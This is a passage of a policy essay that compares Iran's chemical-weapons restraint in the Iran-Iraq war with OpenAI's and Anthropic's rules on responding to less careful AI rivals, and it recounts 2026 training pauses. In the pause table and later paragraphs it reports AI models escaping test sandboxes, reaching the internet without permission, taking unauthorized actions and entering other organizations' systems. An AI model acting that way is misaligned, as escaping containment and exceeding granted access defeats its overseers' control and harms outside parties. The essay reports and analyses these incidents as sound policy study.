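Iraq's reservation to the Geneva Protocol gave its officials a legal reason to claim that Iran had used gas first, as Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz did in July 1988. Iraq's own intelligence files contradict this claim. Wilson Center's *Part II* reports that the files list only four Iranian uses of any gas before April 1987, all of them tear gas, the first in 1983.

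Simonen (2017) concludes in *Chemical weapons, Ayatollah Khomeini and Islamic law* that any Iranian use of gas would have broken the Protocol, because Iran had made no reservation to it. Eisenstadt (2014) writes in *What Iran's Chemical Past Tells Us About Its Nuclear Future* that Iran shared a common view that the Protocol allowed a victim to reply in kind.

Iranian officials said from 1984 that they might use gas. Their statements often followed the legal pattern for a reprisal. The ambassador to the UN, for instance, said retaliation would be justified only after every other means of stopping Iraq had failed. In March 1985 President Ali Khamenei publicly gave Iraq an ultimatum. In December 1987 the prime minister, Mir Hossein Mousavi, announced that Iran was producing chemical weapons, then said within days that it was merely able to produce them and would do so "only when Islam allows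 us."

Zanders thinks these threats were a weak attempt to deter Iraq and were meant mainly to frighten the Security Council into restraining it. They failed at both, although Iraq did not ignore them. One Iraqi intelligence assessment warned that Iran was likely to use gas against Baghdad.

Iran's threats also conflicted with its claim that it was holding back on principle. Eisenstadt suggests that Iranian leaders may have kept Khomeini's religious ruling secret because publishing it would have made the threats less believable. Iraq would have had little reason to fear retaliation from a government known to consider retaliation a sin. But preparing openly to retaliate made Iran look less like an innocent victim.

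### The dispute over Iranian use

American forces captured Iraq's intelligence files after the 2003 invasion. For the period from April 9, 1987, to May 28, 1988, the files list six Iranian attacks with mustard gas, one with phosgene, which damages the lungs, and one with a gas the Iraqis could not identify. Iraqi troops also captured 141 mortar shells they believed held mustard gas.

UN investigators could not confirm any of these attacks. In the spring of 1987 they examined Iraqi soldiers who had clearly been exposed to mustard gas and apparently to phosgene. They could not establish the cause but suspected Iraq's own weapons. Wind had blown Iraqi gas back over Iraqi lines before, and Iraqi shells leaked. The artillery shells that Iraq presented as Iranian contained no trace of mustard gas.

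The 141 mortar shells, which the investigators saw in July 1988, were more puzzling. A detector reacted to a blistering agent in the crates, but the liquid from the shell they tested contained water and thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard gas, and no mustard gas itself. The investigators thought somebody could theoretically have filled the shells with watery manufacturing waste by mistake. Iraqi chemists tested a captured shell and found mustard gas with a different composition from Iraq's own.

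In 2001, before the files came to light, Zanders concluded that Iran could not have mounted a significant chemical attack until well into 1987, though he thought occasional use was probable. Eisenstadt argued in 2014 that the files deserved more attention because Iraqi officers had written them to inform their own forces, not to persuade the public. Zanders replied in 2019 that "a few munitions do not make a warfare capacity," and that the officers might have blamed Iran for their own accidents.

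Zanders and Eisenstadt partly answer different questions, because a country can fire a few gas shells without being able to fight a chemical war. Eisenstadt himself says there is no definitive proof that Iran fired any. Still, the files are more credible because, unlike Iraqi propaganda, they contain no claim that Iran was to blame for Halabja or used lethal gas first. It therefore seems more likely than not that Iran used chemical weapons on a small scale in the last 16 months of the war, but accidents could explain several of the eight incidents.

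Iran denies that it ever used chemical weapons or even filled any munitions with chemical agents. It told the American government in 2004 that it had made 24 metric tons of mustard agents in 1987 and 1988, kept them in barrels and destroyed them after the war. That account is hard to believe because in 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found 517 artillery shells and eight aircraft bombs filled with mustard gas, with Persian markings. Wilson Center's *Part I* connects these munitions to a wartime trade in which Iran received sea mines or missiles from Libya. Iran could conceivably have captured the shells from Iraq, but its troops never overran an Iraqi airfield where they could have found the bombs.

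Even if every Iraqi report is accurate, the two sides' use of gas was nowhere near equal:

| | Iraq | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical agent** | About 2,540 tons used | 24 tons made, by its own account |
| **Munitions** | About 101,000 used | 141 captured mortar shells, contents disputed |
| **Attacks, apart from tear gas** | Throughout 1983 to 1988 | Eight in Iraqi files, none confirmed |

The Iraqi quantities come from Iraq's later declarations to the UN. Iran's total declared production was less than 1% of the amount Iraq used. Eisenstadt estimates that Iraqi gas killed more than 5,000 Iranians and injured 100,000. Iraq probably lost more soldiers to its own gas than to Iran's.

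### Why Iran held back

Khomeini's religious objection is the explanation Iranian officials give most often. The main witness is Mohsen Rafighdoost, the wartime minister for the Revolutionary Guards. In a 2014 interview with the journalist Gareth Porter, which appears in Common Dreams' *When the Ayatollah Said No to Nukes* (2014), Rafighdoost said that when he proposed work on chemical weapons in 1984, Khomeini told him that Islam forbade them and that he should make gas masks and antidotes instead.

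After the attack on Sardasht, Rafighdoost's ministry and the defense ministry began producing mustard agents without telling Khomeini. When Rafighdoost told him, probably in December 1987, Khomeini again refused to allow it and asked, "If we produce chemical weapons, what is the difference between me and Saddam?"

This account is one participant's memory of private meetings nearly 30 years earlier, and he told it while Iran was trying to convince the world that a similar ruling kept it from building nuclear weapons. Nobody has published a text of Khomeini's ruling. Other evidence suggests that the religious objection had exceptions. According to a 1985 Iranian army book, Muslims must use chemical weapons if the enemies of Islam do. And if Rafighdoost's story is true, his own ministry made the forbidden agents three years after Khomeini refused permission.

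Eisenstadt compares the gas decision with Iran's response to air raids on its cities. Iranian leaders also had religious doubts about bombing Iraqi cities in return, because it would kill civilians. Khomeini allowed it on the condition that Iran announce each attack by radio so that people could leave. Iran then fired about 440 rockets and missiles at Iraqi cities and towns, killing or wounding more than 1,000 civilians. Eisenstadt infers that Iran would probably have used gas too if it had been able to and had seen an advantage. The comparison is good but not exact, because Islamic jurists objected to poison itself, and a radio warning would not have addressed that objection.

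Iran's inability to retaliate in kind better explains its restraint in the first four years. An Iraqi assessment of December 1986 found that Iran could make only small amounts of mustard gas, so it would have given up little by renouncing chemical weapons. But Iran may have lacked gas partly because Khomeini refused to approve a program in 1984, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. American intelligence dates the start of Iran's program to 1983, which would mean that work was under way despite his refusal.

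By 1988 Iran had mustard agent, and fear of retaliation becomes a more important explanation for its restraint. Khomeini's biographer Baqer Moin, whom Eisenstadt cites, writes that the Revolutionary Guards asked to use gas that summer as the front collapsed. Rafsanjani persuaded Khomeini to refuse, arguing that Iraq might respond by putting chemical warheads on the missiles it was firing at Tehran. Iraq could hit Tehran with more missiles than Iran could fire back, so a chemical exchange would have gone badly for Iran. That Khomeini needed persuading suggests he had not already settled the matter on religious grounds.

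Iran also had a diplomatic reason not to retaliate in kind. Its appeals to the UN depended on the contrast with Iraq, which may be why Mousavi withdrew his announcement so quickly. In an unusually frank account in 1999, two Iranian diplomats, Mohammad Reza Alborzi and Mohammad Javad Zarif, wrote that religious leaders had found it hard to condone gas "even as reprisal," and that Iran's primitive weapons were no match for Iraq's.

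Simonen concludes that religious rules restrained Iran but were not decisive, and that they lost force as outsiders did nothing. At first Khomeini and senior clerics condemned chemical weapons, and Iran relied on diplomacy. When diplomacy failed, soldiers pressed for a military response. Khomeini was meanwhile developing a doctrine under which the survival of the Islamic state could override religious law, even the duty of pilgrimage. This let officials argue from necessity, and the government could disregard clerics who still objected. Because Khomeini was ill by 1987, Simonen can't say whether he approved the change or his officials went around him.

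The order of events fits this account, but Iraqi attacks also worsened in the same years, so Iran might have started making gas after Sardasht even if the Security Council had been sterner. Without access to Iranian archives, we can say only that religion probably delayed the program, while weakness and fear kept Iran from using much of what it made.

### What restraint cost and gained

Iraq's gas killed thousands of Iranians, but Iran's restraint did not necessarily raise the death toll. Retaliation might have saved some of them if Iran had built a credible arsenal by 1985, before Iraq began attacking towns. It might equally have led Iraq to gas Tehran, since Iraq had started its chemical weapons program in the 1970s and would have kept its lead. Better masks in 1983 would have saved lives without that risk.

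Iran's restraint spared Iraqi civilians, and possibly Iranian ones. It also preserved Iran's standing as a victim, though this helped it little during the war. MERIP's *Iran's Nuclear Posture and the Scars of War* (2005) describes six years of increasingly sophisticated legal appeals that the UN largely ignored. Soon after the war, Rafsanjani said that international laws were "only drops of ink on paper" and that Iran should at least consider chemical and biological weapons for its defense.

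Iran nevertheless destroyed its declared stocks and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. By then UN inspectors had dismantled Iraq's arsenal, and Iranian industry needed chemical imports that it might have lost if Iran had stayed out. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker 2026), published by an advocacy group, reports that the United States and several allies believe Iran has kept a secret program.

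Iran's restraint did not stop Iraq from using more gas, and deadlier kinds, as the war went on. Iraq gained ground with it and faced little retaliation and almost no consequences from other countries. A victim's restraint can avoid adding a second source of harm to a conflict, but it gives the offender no reason to stop unless someone else provides one. The case doesn't show that retaliating in kind would have worked, because Iran never had the means to try it on a large scale.

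The Iranian case is also a reason to be careful when interpreting restraint. By loose analogy, an AI company that keeps its safeguards while it lacks a competitive product may be principled or merely weak, and its rivals will learn which only when it catches up.

### Syria and Ukraine

Governments have responded to chemical attacks since 1988 with sanctions, exclusion and conventional military force, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from replying in kind.

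Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. That year the U.S. government (2018) certified that Syria was breaking the convention, citing "ongoing Syrian use". In April 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. They later voted to curb exports of chemicals to the country. Syria rejected that decision, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria*.

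None of this brought full disarmament. The prospects improved only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The following October, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, approved faster destruction of any weapons left in Syria. It was still issuing monthly progress reports in February 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

Russia has been harder to influence. The American certification of 2018 also covered Russia, because of a nerve agent attack in Britain that March. The United States (2025) told the OPCW that Russia was using chemical munitions in Ukraine, including chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The OPCW had by then repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front, but the accusation about chloropicrin came from the United States. Western governments had already imposed sanctions on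 Russian military units and officials over the attacks.

These responses had an advantage over replying in kind because they did not put more gas on the battlefield. But the Syrian government survived them for years with Russian support, and Russia can veto any Security Council measure against itself. Iran had faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when investigators established that Iraq was using gas but the governments able to punish Iraq preferred not to.

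## How AI companies say they will respond, and what they have done

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, have published rules on what they may do if a competitor takes fewer precautions than they do. Each company wrote its own rules and can change them at any time, so a rival can't rely on them as it could on a treaty.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI. A model has High capability if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it creates a new route to severe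 harm. OpenAI must not deploy a High model without adequate safeguards. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

The clause on rivals appears under the heading "Marginal risk". It begins from the possibility that another developer will release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could greatly increase the danger to the world, and that OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce it. The company may respond by lowering the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

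- It must rigorously confirm what has happened.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), states the first condition a little more strictly. The company promises to confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed", so a careless release that made little difference to the world would not be enough.

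Under this clause, the company in the opening example could match its rival only in part. It could let more borderline requests from security engineers through its filter, but it could not switch the filter off. How far it could go is harder to say, because judging which company is "more protective" requires ranking their safeguards. If the rival has a worse filter but guards its weights better, the answer depends on which danger OpenAI considers more important.

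A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI does not invoke the clause. Before a deployment, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates from rivals' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this step, so a careless rival could lower OpenAI's standard for sufficient safeguards without any public acknowledgment.

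OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI commits to keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, so the later document did not replace the clause. OpenAI began changing its safety practices again in August 2026, and the clause's April 2025 wording may change.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

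Anthropic began with a much stricter rule. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic called the set of protections for each level an AI Safety Level. The rule concerned the risk from Anthropic's own models and applied whether or not other developers did the same.

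Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that arrangement. Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4 (2026), the latest of four minor revisions since then, the company writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

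For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans nearly match what it recommends for all developers. It expects to keep meeting the industry standard for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its plans and recommendations differ for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious research on security, detailed logs of its internal AI development, and published reports on the remaining risk. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could carry out all of them and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

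Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise in anticipation of what rivals might do. A state could not justify a reprisal this early, because a reprisal must respond to an earlier violation.

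### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out three situations in which competitors' behavior does commit Anthropic to something. The first two concern "highly capable" models. A model meets this definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years of progress at the old pace in one year. For example, if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

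**Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic says it will meet or exceed its competitors' overall standard if it has strong evidence that all those with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It says it will delay until it can meet that standard.

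**General upleveling.** If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

All three are promises to hold back or to copy a more careful rival, so they do not permit matching a rival by lowering safeguards. The appendix is conditional restraint, and announcing it in advance gives competitors some reason to show that they are careful. But it contains no commitment for a close race in which one company is careless, which is the case that originally worried Anthropic. In that case, Anthropic keeps its own list of plans and says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" if that would make its models safer.

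One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models, and each independently has an 80% chance of strong safeguards. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each of them, so the promise is even less likely to take effect. That likelihood falls further as more competitors build such models, even if they are just as careful on average.

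The first promise is more valuable because it doesn't require any rival to be careful. It commits a leader to using its lead for safety, roughly as the leading country does in Gan's model of a 12-month pause. But it applies only if Anthropic believes it is far enough ahead, and a company worried about its competitors will tend to underestimate its lead.

Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta instead built the comparison with rivals into its definition of danger. Under its Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that can only do what a rival's model already does may therefore never cross the threshold, and Meta would not need a separate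 clause about rivals.

### The reprisal test applied to companies

Anthropic's policy covers decisions to go ahead partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, though it has no clause quite like OpenAI's. If Anthropic relies on this reasoning and judges that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

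The table applies the main conditions for a lawful reprisal to these rules and to OpenAI's clause.

| | OpenAI's clause, 2025 | Anthropic's marginal-risk rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who finds the facts** | OpenAI | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| **Warning to the rival** | None required | None required |
| **Proportionality** | No meaningful rise in overall risk; safeguards must stay above the rival's | Anthropic must explain whether benefits justify the risks |
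| **Publicity** | Public acknowledgment | Published report, with redactions |
| **End point** | None stated | None stated, but a new report every three to six months |
| **Aim** | Adjusting to a more dangerous world | Keeping the ability to do safety research and shape policy |

OpenAI's clause does well on publicity, and it limits the size of the response more strictly than the law of war does. A lawful reprisal may do as much damage as the original violation, but OpenAI's clause forbids any response that meaningfully adds to the danger. Anthropic does better on authority because it refers the decision to a level above the chief executive, much as the law of war reserves reprisals for the highest level of government.

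Both sets of rules handle fact-finding badly because they let a company judge for itself whether its rival is careless. A company that wants to loosen its safeguards has a commercial interest in deciding that the rival is. Anthropic requires outside reviewers only when a risk report covers highly capable models and leaves out information the reviewers would consider important, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Churchill's refusal to let neutral observers confirm a German gas attack had the same weakness, though he at least stood to lose a great deal if he was wrong.

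The most important omissions are a warning and an end point, and both would be easy to add. A company could tell its rival what it had found, allow 30 days for a reply, and promise to restore its own safeguards within a month of the rival doing the same. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has written such conditions, probably because neither is trying to change its rival's behavior. In the law of war, these conditions help distinguish reprisals from revenge. Here they distinguish enforcement from the other two reasons for matching a rival, and both companies' rules serve those other reasons. OpenAI wants to avoid the burden of safeguards that no longer reduce much risk, and Anthropic wants to stay near the front of AI development.

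The comparison with reprisals also fails for a more basic reason, which is that a less careful developer usually hasn't broken any law or any promise to its competitors. The clause could still deter such a developer slightly, because a company that drops its filter to win customers will win fewer if OpenAI relaxes its own. But OpenAI has said only that it "could" adjust, so a competitor has no particular reason to expect this response and can't be deterred by it.

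### How marginal risk adds up

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This argument is sometimes right, for example when criminals already have an equally capable model without a filter. It becomes a problem when several companies reason this way in turn.

Suppose three companies' models together create a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills thousands of people. Each company is willing to loosen its safeguards if this raises the total risk by no more than a tenth, an increase it doesn't consider meaningful. Company A loosens first, B responds to A, and C responds to both. A then finds that its rivals have caught up and loosens again. The table gives the yearly risk after each step.

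| | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | 1.10% | 1.21% | 1.33% |
| **Second round** | 1.46% | 1.61% | 1.77% |
| **Third round** | 1.95% | 2.14% | 2.36% |

After three rounds the risk has more than doubled, although each company can truthfully report that it never raised the existing risk by more than a tenth. The mistake is in the word "unavoidably". A assumes that its own actions don't affect the risk from B and C, but they loosened their safeguards partly because A had. If A had counted their responses in the first round, it would have put its own contribution at 0.33 percentage points instead of 0.10.

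A fixed baseline would stop this. If all three had to compare the total with the original 1%, A's first step would use up the whole allowance and B would have to keep its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed baselines for some decisions. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. So a model doesn't stop counting as dangerous because a rival has released a similar one. The companies let the baseline move only when they decide how much protection a dangerous model needs.

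OpenAI's fourth condition would partly solve this problem. If A, B and C all had to stay more protective than whichever rival they were responding to, B could not respond to A by cutting its protections to A's level, and the cuts would get smaller each time. But the condition doesn't help against a company outside the arrangement. Suppose the three all block 99% of dangerous requests and a newcomer blocks 40%. They could then drop to just above 40%, and if the newcomer later dropped to 10%, they could drop again. The least careful company would be setting the standard, which Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

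Anthropic relies on disclosure instead. It has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total risk. Regulators and the public could then see that total rising, but nothing in the policy would stop the increase.

### The dispute over the promise to pause

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said the old policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the old policy's publication. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it reported that this mostly failed.

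The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time they ended. Meanwhile, governments had come to care more about competitiveness. Some protections that the old policy would have required at higher levels were also probably beyond what any single company could achieve. Anthropic cited the example of the strictest security standard in a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The report describes that standard as "currently not possible".

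Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it argued that admitting the problem was more honest. This is a fair point, since a standard nobody can fail gives no protection. But it better supports changing the impossible requirements than giving up the promise to pause, because a company that can't protect its model's weights against a powerful state can still decline to train the model.

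Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was committing itself irrevocably.

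That defense works better against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise than against the charge that the promise was weak. Anyone who took the pause commitment as a reason to work for Anthropic, or to worry less about it, was relying on something the company had reserved the right to withdraw just when it would become hard to keep. That right also depended on what other developers actually did, and Anthropic has written that the situation it fears hasn't arisen yet.

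Another objection is that Anthropic underestimates what a pause would do. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* rejects the idea that a less cautious company would simply take Anthropic's place, because this ignores how others might react. It cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that alarmed officials in several countries, and argues that a leading company might affect governments more if it stopped work because it thought the danger too great. A pause would at least be a clearer signal than an ambiguous test result.

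A reader called RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), uses numbers to argue for staying in the race. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and about 60% when anyone else does, then Anthropic would lower the odds of a good outcome by stopping alone. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is common, and it leaves out two things.

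Staying in the race doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will win it. If its chance of winning is one in three, the chance of a good outcome is a third of 80% plus two thirds of 60%, or about 67%. Stopping might make rivals and governments more careful, and it would be the better choice if that raised the chance of a good outcome without Anthropic from 60% to above 67%. Gan's results for one restrained laboratory suggest that rivals would respond only slightly. But that model leaves out governments, which are the ones the critics hope to influence.

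Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a broader theory of why the company should stay near the front. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy good practices to attract employees and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front.

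Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, uses both admissions against him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws others into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He believes the best available practices are still far from adequate, which would make this a poor trade. Much of the disagreement is about how close current methods are to adequate. Spreading them is worth some extra speed if they are nearly good enough, but otherwise that speed leaves less time to find better ones.

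### Withheld models and paused training

Companies have held back models on their own several times, and the older cases ended similarly. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write plausible text. It released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam, and then released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates published a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI released the full version in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

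Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This was marginal-risk reasoning, three years before Anthropic wrote rules for it. Neither the delay nor the release shows reciprocity between rivals, since Anthropic's restraint lost its purpose when other companies caught up.

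The pauses of 2026 mostly concerned training, not release.

| Start | Company | What it stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summer 2026** | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents, one involving unauthorized actions by a model | Several weeks |
| **August 2026** | OpenAI | Some frontier training | A model escaped its test environment | Two weeks |
| **September 2026** | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A model gained internet access without permission | 11 days |
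| **November 2026** | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks |

OpenAI was the first to announce a pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and that the company had moved resources to safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI had found that its coming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. If "critical" is used as the Preparedness Framework defines it, OpenAI was close to the point at which its rules require it to stop development. Those rules concern only what OpenAI's own model can do, and the clause on marginal risk is the only exemption based on a rival's conduct.

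At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own, days after insisting that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before it could go back.

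Anthropic's and OpenAI's moves could have matched without either company responding to the other, although the announcements alone might suggest that Anthropic copied OpenAI. Anthropic gave its own incidents as the reason for its move, and the two companies were building similar systems that failed in similar ways. In the race experiment, the moves of the two copies of Claude Opus 5 also matched without either copy responding to the other.

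OpenAI's second pause was also a response to a failure. According to the company's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model got around its security controls and reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Both pauses lasted two weeks or less, which gave the company time to repair its containment but was too short to test whether competitors would wait for it.

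Anthropic's delay in November is the best candidate for unilateral restraint, because no accident forced it. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

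A six-week delay could use up much of Anthropic's lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic was three months ahead, it would lose almost half of that lead. Investors didn't seem to mind. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had been circulating that weekend, so the rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution.

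Others doubted that the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. The Soviet test halt of 1958 raised the same suspicion because it came at the end of a series of tests. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause that had been announced so publicly. That is a reason to believe pretraining has stopped, but employees might see nothing to expose if the pause simply came at a convenient time.

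News reports also differ about what Anthropic stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz writes mainly about a delay in training, and Nolan describes both. The difference matters to rivals because a pause in releases gives them an immediate chance to win customers over, while a delay in training holds back a product that customers would not have seen for months.

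So far, rivals have copied the less demanding steps more readily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that when Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised almost at once to do the same. On the day Anthropic announced its training delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. These proposals are for all companies, and they burden OpenAI much less than six weeks without pretraining would.

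Anthropic has also been cautious about how much it does alone. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Both companies have also released some models to selected partners first. This costs less than a pause, because the partners still pay, and it keeps the newest models away from most people who might misuse them.

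Anthropic paused training twice in the ten months after it gave up its promise to pause. It had said that it remained free to do so, and in April 2026 it added a sentence to the policy to make this clearer, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its list of revisions. Anthropic is also free to decide when to resume. Outsiders could have checked a pause under the old policy against a published standard, but they have no such standard for the current pause, which will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

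Neither company appears to have invoked its rules on less careful rivals. OpenAI's clause would require a public acknowledgment, so its use should be easy to notice. But the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary review would not produce one, and a company that expects less of its safeguards because competitors have weaker ones may never need the clause.

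## Responses that leave one's own safeguards in place

A company that keeps its misuse filter after a rival drops its own can still respond, and so can its suppliers, its government and the people the rival's model may harm. The table lists the main options with rough speeds, which assume that someone already knows what the rival did.

| Response | Who can use it | Cost to the rival | Speed | How it fails |
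|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publicity** | Anyone with evidence | Reputation, some customers | Days | Customers may prefer the unfiltered model |
| **Refusing business** | Suppliers, large customers | Computing power or revenue | Days for cloud services, months for chips | Another supplier steps in |
| **Liability** | People the system has harmed | Damages, dearer insurance | Years | The harm exceeds what the company can pay |
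| **Regulation** | Governments | Delay, fines, a lost market | Months to years | The rival operates elsewhere |
| **Export controls** | Governments with a key supplier | Chips or technology | Months to years | Smuggling, substitutes, ideas that spread anyway |
| **Defenses against the harm** | Likely victims, governments, other developers | Almost nothing | Days for a software patch, years for a vaccine | Nobody foresaw the danger |
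| **Sabotage** | Powerful states | Possibly the whole project | Hours to months | The attack misses, or starts a war |

When a state uses the milder options, they are usually retorsion, since it rarely owes a rival chips or customers.

### Publicity and incident reports

Publicity works best against a lapse that any customer can confirm, such as a missing filter. Other lapses often become public only if the company reports them, as several companies did in 2026. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had reached beyond their tests.

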